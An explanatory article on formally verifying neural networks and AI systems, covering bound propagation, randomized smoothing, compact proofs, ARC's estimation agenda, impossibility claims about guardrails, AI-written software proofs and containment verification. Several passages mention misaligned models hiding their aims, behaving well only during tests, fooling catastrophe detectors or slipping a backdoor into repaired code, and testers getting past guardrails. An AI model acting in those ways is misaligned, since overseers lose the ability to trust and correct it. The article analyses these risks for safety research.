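The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but left 77 of 200 problems unsolved for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention, which multiplies values computed from the input together and applies exponentials to them. Straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit a ReLU. The comparison isn't quite fair, because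 the benchmark leaves out transformer problems that basic linear bounds could already solve. But its transformers are also unusually simple, with two or three layers. They label only about 60% of images correctly, and the problems allow each colour value to change by just one step out of 255.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a transformer benchmark. The benchmark can't confirm whether this is a breakthrough, because its makers had filtered out nearly all problems with known counterexamples. A faulty program that always returned "proved" would probably get a perfect score too. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

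This is a general weakness of verification in practice, because the program implementing a sound method may have bugs. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels may get different labels on different machines. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to write out their proofs in a form that other programs can check.

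Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but training for stronger guarantees lowers accuracy. One of the competition's classifiers, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value, labels 84% of ordinary test images correctly and has a proof of robustness for 66%. For a version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. Even on networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

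### Randomized smoothing

Another approach doesn't calculate bounds through the network at all. Randomized smoothing, which *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) describes and uses as a defence, adds random noise to an input many times and runs the classifier on every noisy copy. The most common label becomes the answer. If σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get this label, the answer can't change for any input within a distance of

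R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and p must be above one half. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, for example, R is about 0.58. The reason is that two nearby inputs have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies. Moving the input slightly can only change a limited share of the labels, so a large majority must survive.

This works for a network of any size or design, because it only requires running the network. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and it is probabilistic because p comes from a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026) points out that existing methods wrongly certify up to 0.1% of inputs, which it describes as too many for security, and that certifying one image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs.

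*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a direct calculation, and it certifies more images than standard smoothing. The guarantees still cover only small changes. One of the earlier methods in its comparison certifies 69.8% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, when the changes to all colour values add up to at most 0.5. This falls to 29.2% when the changes can add up to 3, which is enough to turn a single black pixel white if colour values run from 0 to 1.

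The certificates can also understate robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to a network-attack detector built on a language model. In tests with one kind of attack, the detector's measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points above the certified level. Part of that gap exists because the measured figure excludes cases that the detector got wrong without any attack.

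*LipNeXt* provides deterministic certificates for image classifiers with a billion parameters. It designs the network to limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the top label's lead over the runner-up can shrink by at most 2 per unit of change in the input, a lead of 1 guarantees that the label will stay the same for any input change smaller than 0.5, without a search through cases. Large networks can therefore have guarantees if their designers plan for them from the start, at least for small changes to images.

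### Why language models resist verification

A language model with 14 billion parameters is small by present standards, but it has about 100 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and almost 200,000 times as many as the competition's transformers. It also runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) in its answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next run. A proof about a whole answer would need bounds that stay tight through hundreds of runs, and bounds already loosen within one.

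The number of possible inputs also makes verification hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ possible inputs of ten tokens, or about 10⁴⁷. Checking them all at a trillion inputs a second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every input, since any input it skips might be the one that fails.

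Images are easier to verify than text because their variants fit inside a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each number, and bound propagation can deal with the whole box at once. This works even though an image can have far more variants than there are ten-token sentences. Even if each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants. Pictures inside a small enough box also look the same to a person, so they should clearly all get the same label.

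Sentences have no natural distance of this kind. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" differ by one character, and the difference could be fatal. "Is this safe for a toddler?" and "Can my two-year-old have some?" share no words, but a pharmacist would answer both in much the same way. A guarantee for all inputs within two changed characters would therefore cover sentences that need different answers and leave out most rephrasings of the same question.

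The safeNLP benchmark tries to get around this by moving the problem from words to numbers. It has two small networks, one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that handles medical questions. The benchmark uses variants of each sentence, made by adding typos, changing words or paraphrasing. A language model turns each variant into a list of numbers, and the benchmark defines the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the variants of a sentence. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in that box.

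α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, but in 662 of them it found a point with the wrong label. Such a point may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write, so a counterexample doesn't always reveal a real mistake. A successful proof has the opposite weakness, because a customer may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also covers only the small network and not the language model that produced the numbers. Its makers suggest using verified networks as filters that screen messages before a larger model sees them.

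The method behind *LipNeXt* may not carry over to text either. Agarwal and colleagues argue that limiting how fast a transformer's output can change as its input changes prevents the sharp shifts of attention that many tasks require. The limit also applies to distances between the numbers that represent tokens, which differ from distances in meaning.

### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the language model with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states, and each token moves it between states with certain weights. The value of a text is calculated by multiplying the weights along each possible path through the states and adding up the results. This value could represent the probability that a language model produces the text. Computer scientists have studied automata for decades and have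 standard methods for comparing them and checking their properties.

The proposed conversion has two steps. The first rewrites the attention calculation in a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps running totals. The second builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to some maximum length. Each cell contains the recurrent network's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If every row is a combination of a small number of patterns, an automaton with the same number of states can reproduce the table exactly. Otherwise, the method keeps the strongest patterns and bounds the error.

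The table is too large for this to be practical on real models. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum of two tokens for each beginning and ending, it would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or more than 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. Raising the maximum by one token multiplies the number of cells by 2.5 billion. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer for this reason, and they expect any approach based on automata to face the same tradeoff between accuracy and computation. Their theory also covers only one layer of attention, while large language models have dozens.

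### Verifying a small part

A proposal for robots has got further by leaving the large model unverified. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, divide the robot's control system in two. A large model interprets camera images and spoken or written instructions, and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction, and it alone chooses the robot's next action. The property to prove has the form

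if the sensor readings s are in a dangerous region, then for every possible message z from the large model, the small network does not choose an unsafe action.

The proof covers every possible message from the large model. It still holds if the large model misreads its instructions or hallucinates a clear path, because the resulting message is still a list of numbers between −1 and 1.

In simulated navigation tasks, the verifier certified between 79% and 99% of the small network's possible inputs as safe. For the rest, a separate program called a shield checks each action as the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. With the shield, no robot broke a safety rule in simulation, compared with violation rates of up to 2.7% without it. The shield usually reduced the success rate only slightly. In one indoor task, the share of successful runs fell from 73.1% to 71.3%, but with a different large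 model it fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

Corsi and colleagues also tested a physical robot. It reached its goal in 61.1% of 18 runs both with and without the shield, but it collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none with it. By the formula for clean test runs, 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 15%, so the case for safety has to rest mainly on the proof, which is probabilistic. In the simulations, the target was 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified region was unsafe. A robot that spent much of its time in that 0.5% could break the rules more than 0.5% of the time.

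The method also requires describing danger in terms of a few sensor readings. A distance sensor can show that a wall is close, but Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that a glass is too near the edge of a table. The pharmacy's chatbot has the same problem. Whether a dose is dangerous may depend on an illness the customer mentioned ten messages earlier, and only the large, unverified model can interpret that.

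## What can be proved about a system that nobody fully understands?

Researchers can prove precise statements about small networks, and the proofs get shorter as they understand a network better. For large models they may have to rely on estimates, and many of the properties people care about most have no formal statement that could be proved. Faster verification tools solve neither problem. The theorems in some recent papers don't support the papers' conclusion that mathematical logic makes reliable safety checks impossible for any AI system.

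### Writing down what to prove

Kohli points out that people can only verify what they can specify. This matters little for simple requirements. For example, a classifier's makers can easily check that it labels its training photographs correctly by running it on all of them. But a task is more than a set of examples. If someone mistakes a child's four-wheeled scooter for a car, a friend can explain that people sit inside cars. The explanation works because the two people share most of the concepts involved, whereas a verifier has only the formula that specifies the requirement.

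People get formulas wrong even for easy tasks. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, and states the requirement for its output A as

for all positions i < j, A[i] ≤ A[j].

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. A verifier would certify the program, and the proof would be correct. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

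"Does not deceive" is much harder to specify, and there is no accepted formula for it. Requiring every statement in the output to be true would count honest mistakes as deception while letting a chatbot mislead people with well-chosen facts. If a customer asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, "many people drink while taking it" may be true and still do harm. Ordinary definitions of deception include intent, since a deceiver tries to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. A formula for that would need terms for what the model believes, what it is trying to do and what the customer will conclude. None of these appears in the model's input or output text, and nobody can reliably determine a model's beliefs from its weights.

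A 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, describes a similar gap between an AI making the world better by its user's standards and only making the user think so. It calls telling these apart "a real technical problem", and says the most neglected part of ARC's plan is the question of what to align a system to. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, so a formula that was right last year may be wrong now. Großmann still wants developers to set the target in advance, because otherwise people could call almost any harmful result "unintended" afterwards.

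Language models could perhaps write the formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for AI agents. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best model trained specially for the task got the meaning right in 34.2%.

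An error of this kind can be hard to see. Suppose a pharmacy wants the rule

no sale happens until a pharmacist has approved it,

and the translation comes out as

whenever a sale happens, a pharmacist approves it at some later time.

A chatbot that sells the medicine on Monday and gets approval on Tuesday satisfies the translated rule, so the verifier reports no violation. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. They also found that models write valid formulas in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, more than 90% of the time, but no study got the share of formulas with the wrong meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. Asking the user about ambiguous wording and breaking long requirements into parts reduce errors but don't eliminate them.

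GPT-4o is far behind current models, which probably translate better. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But someone who understands both the pharmacy's needs and the formal language still has to notice the remaining mistakes. In a new kind of task, there is no correct translation to compare with.

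### How understanding shortens a proof

Even with a perfect formula, a proof can be impractically long if the verifier knows nothing about how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs are few enough to check every one, and the networks get 99.92% right on average.

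The researchers then worked out how the networks do this. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one lower, so 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much as 40. It then copies the number it attends to most, and the order in which the numbers appear hardly matters.

Each proof combines a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a score b from the network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any network of this design,

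b ≤ the network's true accuracy.

The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and four of them show the pattern:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism; it checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
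| The paths and the way attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It works because a network that correctly handles certain simplified inputs, each with at most three different numbers, must also handle the full inputs correctly. The third proof saves more work by treating many small numbers as a group, but its guarantee is much weaker.

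The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee falls because a proof must assume that every part it doesn't explain does as much damage as possible. In the last row, the proof takes the worst case for two quantities separately, although no single input makes both that bad. Interval bounds lose precision for the same reason. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were tighter for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is.

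The method has trouble with small errors that follow no known pattern. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof that can't rule out their all having the same sign has to allow for 100. In these transformers, replacing the whole attention calculation with one simple pattern causes only a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each matrix in the calculation separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, the problem will be much worse in a language model with dozens of layers.

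Researchers have since written useful compact proofs by hand for transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related algebraic tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this manual work the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores using a crosscoder, an extra network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, but the resulting explanation still has to be turned into a formal proof.

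Others have proved narrower statements. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) wrote an algorithm that can prove that a model's output after a certain text will stay the same whatever a user adds, up to a given length. They tested it on a one-layer transformer. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a finding about one input, such as which words the model attends to most, and certify that it holds for every small change to that input. This makes interpretability findings more reliable, but a model with a stable pattern of attention can still give a harmful answer.

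### Estimating without proving

ARC funded the work on compact proofs, but its own plan doesn't assume the worst case. The plan uses heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that parts of a calculation are unrelated unless a connection is known. Such an estimate can be wrong, but it can still be useful when nobody can rule out that small errors add up instead of cancelling out.

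ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each has a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while observing the catastrophe itself would take around 10¹⁸. But multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of catastrophe only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

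ARC wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. The main idea is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that we try. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. If a simple analysis of the weights suggests an average of 0, a mechanistic estimator would raise that only to 100/2ⁿ, unless the network's structure gives a reason to expect the same output on other inputs. This much caution seems excessive for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a model that may recognise tests and behave differently during them.

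ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In its simplest form, the conjecture is that every network has a reasonably short explanation with which an estimator can achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · variance of the output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Sampling has the same expected error for that amount of work. The explanation is for an algorithm, so it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. In that respect ARC's plan differs from most interpretability research, and it could in principle work for a system that no person understands.

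### How well the estimates work so far

ARC first tried to estimate how often trained language models produce rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, so it fails when those inputs are too hard to find. Adversarial training has the same weakness. Activation extrapolation avoids searching for such inputs by fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculating from it how often the output should occur.

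One method for estimating the probability of a rare output splits the model's final internal state into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then assumes the two are independent. It can pair the first part from any sample with the remainder from any other, so 1,000 samples give a million combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with outputs as rare as one in a billion, points out that the method only makes the two parts uncorrelated, which does not guarantee that they are independent. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², then x and y are uncorrelated. Assuming independence would give a probability of 2/9 that x = 0 and y = 1, which can never happen.

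*Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, reports that methods that use the model's internals still outperform naive sampling. ARC then moved to simpler networks, where it could develop the theory. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running it. The networks have random weights and normally distributed random inputs. The method passes an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer, whereas bound propagation passes ranges.

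We can see how this works in a tiny network,

w = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The expressions in brackets then have variance 2. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of its ReLU is σ/√(2π), so

average of w = 2 · √2/√(2π) ≈ 1.13.

Deeper networks are harder because the output of a ReLU is no longer normally distributed, and neurons depend on each other. The method therefore also tracks cumulants, which include the means, the covariances and corrections for how the distribution differs from a normal one.

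In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the new method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. The advantage was greater for rare events. With about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,700. With the same amount of computation, the new method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

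ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because a network with random weights does nothing useful. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In June 2026 the ARC overview admitted that the organisation did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and said that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* had argued that finding explanations seems extremely hard and that nobody knows how to do it. A later reply argued that the plan had become more concrete and no longer needed the step that the critic thought hardest.

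In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. GPT-5.6's success rate on random mathematics problems is easy to measure by testing the model, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how it works.

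In the worst case, inspecting a network's finished weights would be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code except what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, only a record of how training produced them would help, so ARC plans to monitor training from the start.

The plan also needs a specification. ARC assumes a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, perhaps built from other language models, and acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. A very low estimate would then be reassuring only about catastrophes the detector recognises.

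### Does logic rule out a secure filter?

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of rules for proving facts about arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Gregory Chaitin later gave a version based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the number of bits in the smallest program that prints x, so it measures how far x can be compressed. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random string of a million bits almost always has a complexity of about a million.

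Chaitin's theorem is that, for large enough n, a fixed and sound system of rules can't prove that any particular string x needs a program longer than n bits to print it, written K(x) > n, although this is true of most long strings. Suppose it could do so for n = 1,000,000. A program could search all possible proofs until it found one, then print that x. If the search took 10,000 bits of code, plus about 20 bits to state n, a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that was proved to need more than a million, which is a contradiction.

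Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies this argument to guardrails, the filters that block unacceptable prompts. The main theorem is that, for any checker, there is a truth about the blocked prompts that it can't verify. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But the unprovable truth in the proof is

every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n,

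where x is a prompt that the policy blocks. This is a statement about the complexity of x. It has nothing to do with whether x is harmful, and a filter can block x without proving it. The prompt can't be an example of evasion either, because the proof chooses it from the prompts that the policy already blocks.

A filter that rejects every prompt shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Its blocked list is infinite, so the theorem applies and some truths about the complexity of those prompts can't be proved, but no prompt gets through. The theorem also applies to a pharmacy chatbot that accepts only 20 approved questions, but nothing except those questions gets through.

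Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts up to some length. In one part of the proof, the statement about x is false and the checker fails to prove it, as it should, yet Vassilev counts this as confirming a theorem about unprovable truths. With finitely many prompts and a settled policy, a table listing the right decision for each prompt would be a perfect filter. The table would be too large to build, but Gödel's theorem does not rule it out.

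Experiments provide better evidence than the theorem for the practical conclusion that attackers can get past guardrails, since AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules also makes sense without the theorem.

A relevant theorem would have to account for the harmless prompts a filter blocks as well as the harmful ones it accepts. Großmann cites a 2026 result of this kind by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient input filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Blocking every prompt would still stop the attacks, but it would make the model useless. The result establishes a limit on filters, but only for specially constructed models, so it doesn't show that any particular chatbot has the problem.

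### Limits on certifying safe behaviour

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a related argument about certifying individual actions. Here x contains a system's input, its output and the policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, no fixed and sound formal system can prove any statement of the form

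P(x) and K(x) > n.

This is correct, but Chaitin had already shown that the second half is unprovable. Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant actions above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because it leaves out the second half. Suppose the policy limits a car to 50 km/h. A noisy camera image can make x extremely complex, but the verifier only has to compare the car's speed with 50. In general, if a finite calculation can settle whether an action complies, every correct "yes" has a proof from the standard rules of arithmetic.

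No program can fully check some policies, such as a rule that any software an agent writes must never stop running. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem already implied this limit. A sound verifier for such a policy fails to certify some compliant actions, but it never certifies a forbidden one. A robot that waits whenever it lacks a certificate might wait too often, but as long as waiting is safe, this limit gives no reason to expect an accident.

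Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each action instead of relying on one verifier for everything. This may well save work, but the theorem still applies, because Hasan's verifier already receives a proof with each statement.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives several other arguments for impossibility. One is that the safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But measure zero alone doesn't make safe policies unreachable. A straight line also has zero area, and anyone with a ruler can draw one. Similarly, if the rule is that a dose must never exceed 50 mg, a developer can add a final step that caps it at 50 mg. A simple cap wouldn't satisfy the rules Yao has in mind, which depend on context missing from the training data.

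Yao also argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann collects similar results, including the theorem that no program can decide every interesting property of all other programs. These results rule out a fast or universal tool for certifying AI systems of every design, but Großmann notes that they concern the worst case, so restricted systems may still be verifiable. Verifying ReLU networks is also hard in the worst case, yet three tools solved every aircraft problem in the 2026 competition. Developers could also prove the seL4 operating system kernel correct because they designed it with a proof in mind.

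## Does it help to verify the software around the model?

Verifying the software around a model helps against harms that the model can cause only through that software, such as deleting files or sending money, but does little against harms from what the model writes. This approach requires a proof that the ordinary code between the model and the outside world carries out only permitted actions. It requires no proof about the model itself, which is assumed to be capable of requesting any action at any moment. Corsi and colleagues' robot used the same idea, with a small neural network in place of ordinary code.

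Suppose the pharmacy lets its chatbot operate the machine that dispenses medicines. The rule "the machine releases nothing without a pharmacist's approval" is easy to write as a formula, though nobody can write one for good medical advice. The code that enforces this rule might be a few hundred lines long, and formal verification was invented for programs like it.

### What a software proof used to cost

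Until recently, few developers could afford such proofs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work on the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who left formal verification for testing because he couldn't get verification to scale, gives the kernel's length as 8,700 lines of code and that of its proof, with supporting material, as about 200,000. At the same rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. It would probably take longer, because a study of the seL4 proofs and other large ones suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved.

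Changing a verified program also took a lot of work. The seL4 team needed about a person-year to repair the proofs after adding one feature. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who were critics of formal verification, had predicted this problem in 1979. They argued that real programs change constantly and that verifying a modified program may be no easier than verifying the original. Tools that automate more of the work have a related weakness. Amazon's cloud division found that small, seemingly unrelated edits could break finished proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

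Most developers therefore relied on testing, especially fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find any that crash it. Fuzzing finds many bugs in very large programs, but can't show that none are left.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem. They started from existing fuzz tests, each of which has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what Claude proved for each of the 239 entry points:

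for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x.

Exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Memory-safety errors occur when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, for example past the end of a list, and attackers often exploit them to take over a computer. An assertion is a check that a programmer has put in the code. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB is more than 10 to the power of 150 million, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny share of them.

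The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a computer, with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a particular description of how Linux behaves. It covers only the ways the entry point uses the library. It also doesn't rule out wrong results unless an assertion checks for them, so a compression library that silently corrupted every file could still have a valid proof.

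The project took a few weeks. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to the news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 of those lines, three times as many as seL4 needed. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, so some of the proofs apply only to the repaired versions. Claude found no proof for some programs.

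Stronger properties can also be proved. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. In a separate project, ten AI agents wrote a new zlib implementation and proved it correct. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, kirancodes calls this second result a landmark.

Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what is probably the first published proof covering the execution of a complete x86 Linux program, including its standard library. Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers the compiled instructions that the processor executes. This makes the trusted base smaller, because a compiler bug can't invalidate the proof.

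### Letting an untrusted AI write the proof

Nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof, because a program can check them. A proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean has a small core program, its kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), which checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can check it with one multiplication, even if they have good reason to distrust the person who gave it.

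Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models for this reason. If a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. A misaligned model can't get a false theorem past a correct checker either, even if it hides its aims, so the worst it can do with the proof itself is fail to deliver one. Many of the methods in earlier sections, by contrast, fail if a model behaves well only in tests.

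The model could still do harm in other ways. The checker might have a bug, which is why its small size matters. A model that also repairs the program might add a backdoor, and a proof that the program never crashes wouldn't rule that out. The model might also prove the wrong statement.

Making proofs easier to produce also weakens the objection from 1979. If an AI can redo a proof every time the program changes, it matters less that the old proof no longer applies. But after each change, someone has to decide whether the old statement is still the right one to prove.

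### Checking what the theorem means

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the difficult part of verification has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells that kind of expertise, but the evidence they cite comes from independent benchmarks. One example starts from a false claim:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

If 3ˣ = 5, the correct value of 3ˣ⁺² is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. An AI tool translating a false claim about this value into Lean added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim applies to nothing and is trivially true. Lean's kernel would accept a proof of it, and only a person who read the translated statement would notice the problem.

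The mathematical model of the program can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines, it produced roughly the textbook version of Etcd's algorithm. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's actual code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored almost 100% on grammar and around 46% on agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model, because correcting a rule fixes the error for every program. Anthropic's approach largely avoids the problem, since it works on the compiled program and takes its statements from existing tests.

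Human review is necessary, but it isn't very reliable. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The benchmark's developers had accepted all 80. The best argument for human review is that there is much less to review. A person can read a one-page statement several times, and a model of a processor needs careful checking only once, however many proofs rely on it.

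### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this kind of proof to the agent framework, the program that receives an AI agent's requests and carries them out with its tools. The paper represents the AI as a procedure that can return any action in the framework's list at any time. A proof that holds for all of these actions therefore holds whether the model is confused, controlled by an attacker or working against its developers.

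The pharmacy's chatbot might have four actions: answer the customer, look up stock, ask a pharmacist to approve an order, and dispense an order. Let s be the state of the software before a step, a the action that the model requests, e the resulting event in the outside world, and s′ the state afterwards. A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. The pharmacy's policy could be

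if e is "dispense order o", then o is on the list of approved orders in s.

When the model requests "dispense o", the software looks for o on the list and does nothing if it isn't there. The verifier only has to consider four cases, one for each action. Three of the actions never dispense anything, and the fourth dispenses only after checking the list. The proof is much easier than anything in the last two sections because its length depends on the number of possible actions and the code that handles them, not on the model's size.

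However, the policy allows the chatbot to dispense the same approved order any number of times, and the verifier would not have detected this gap. To close it, the pharmacy also needs a condition on s′ requiring that the order is no longer on the list after it is dispensed.

A real framework contains much more code, so Moon and Varshney first prove the policy for a short abstract model of it. Their theorem has two assumptions:

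1. In the abstract model, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
2. The program follows the abstract model. They start in matching states, and for every step the program takes in response to an action, the abstract model has a corresponding step for the same action that leads to matching states again. If the abstract step satisfies the model's policy, the program's step satisfies the program's policy.

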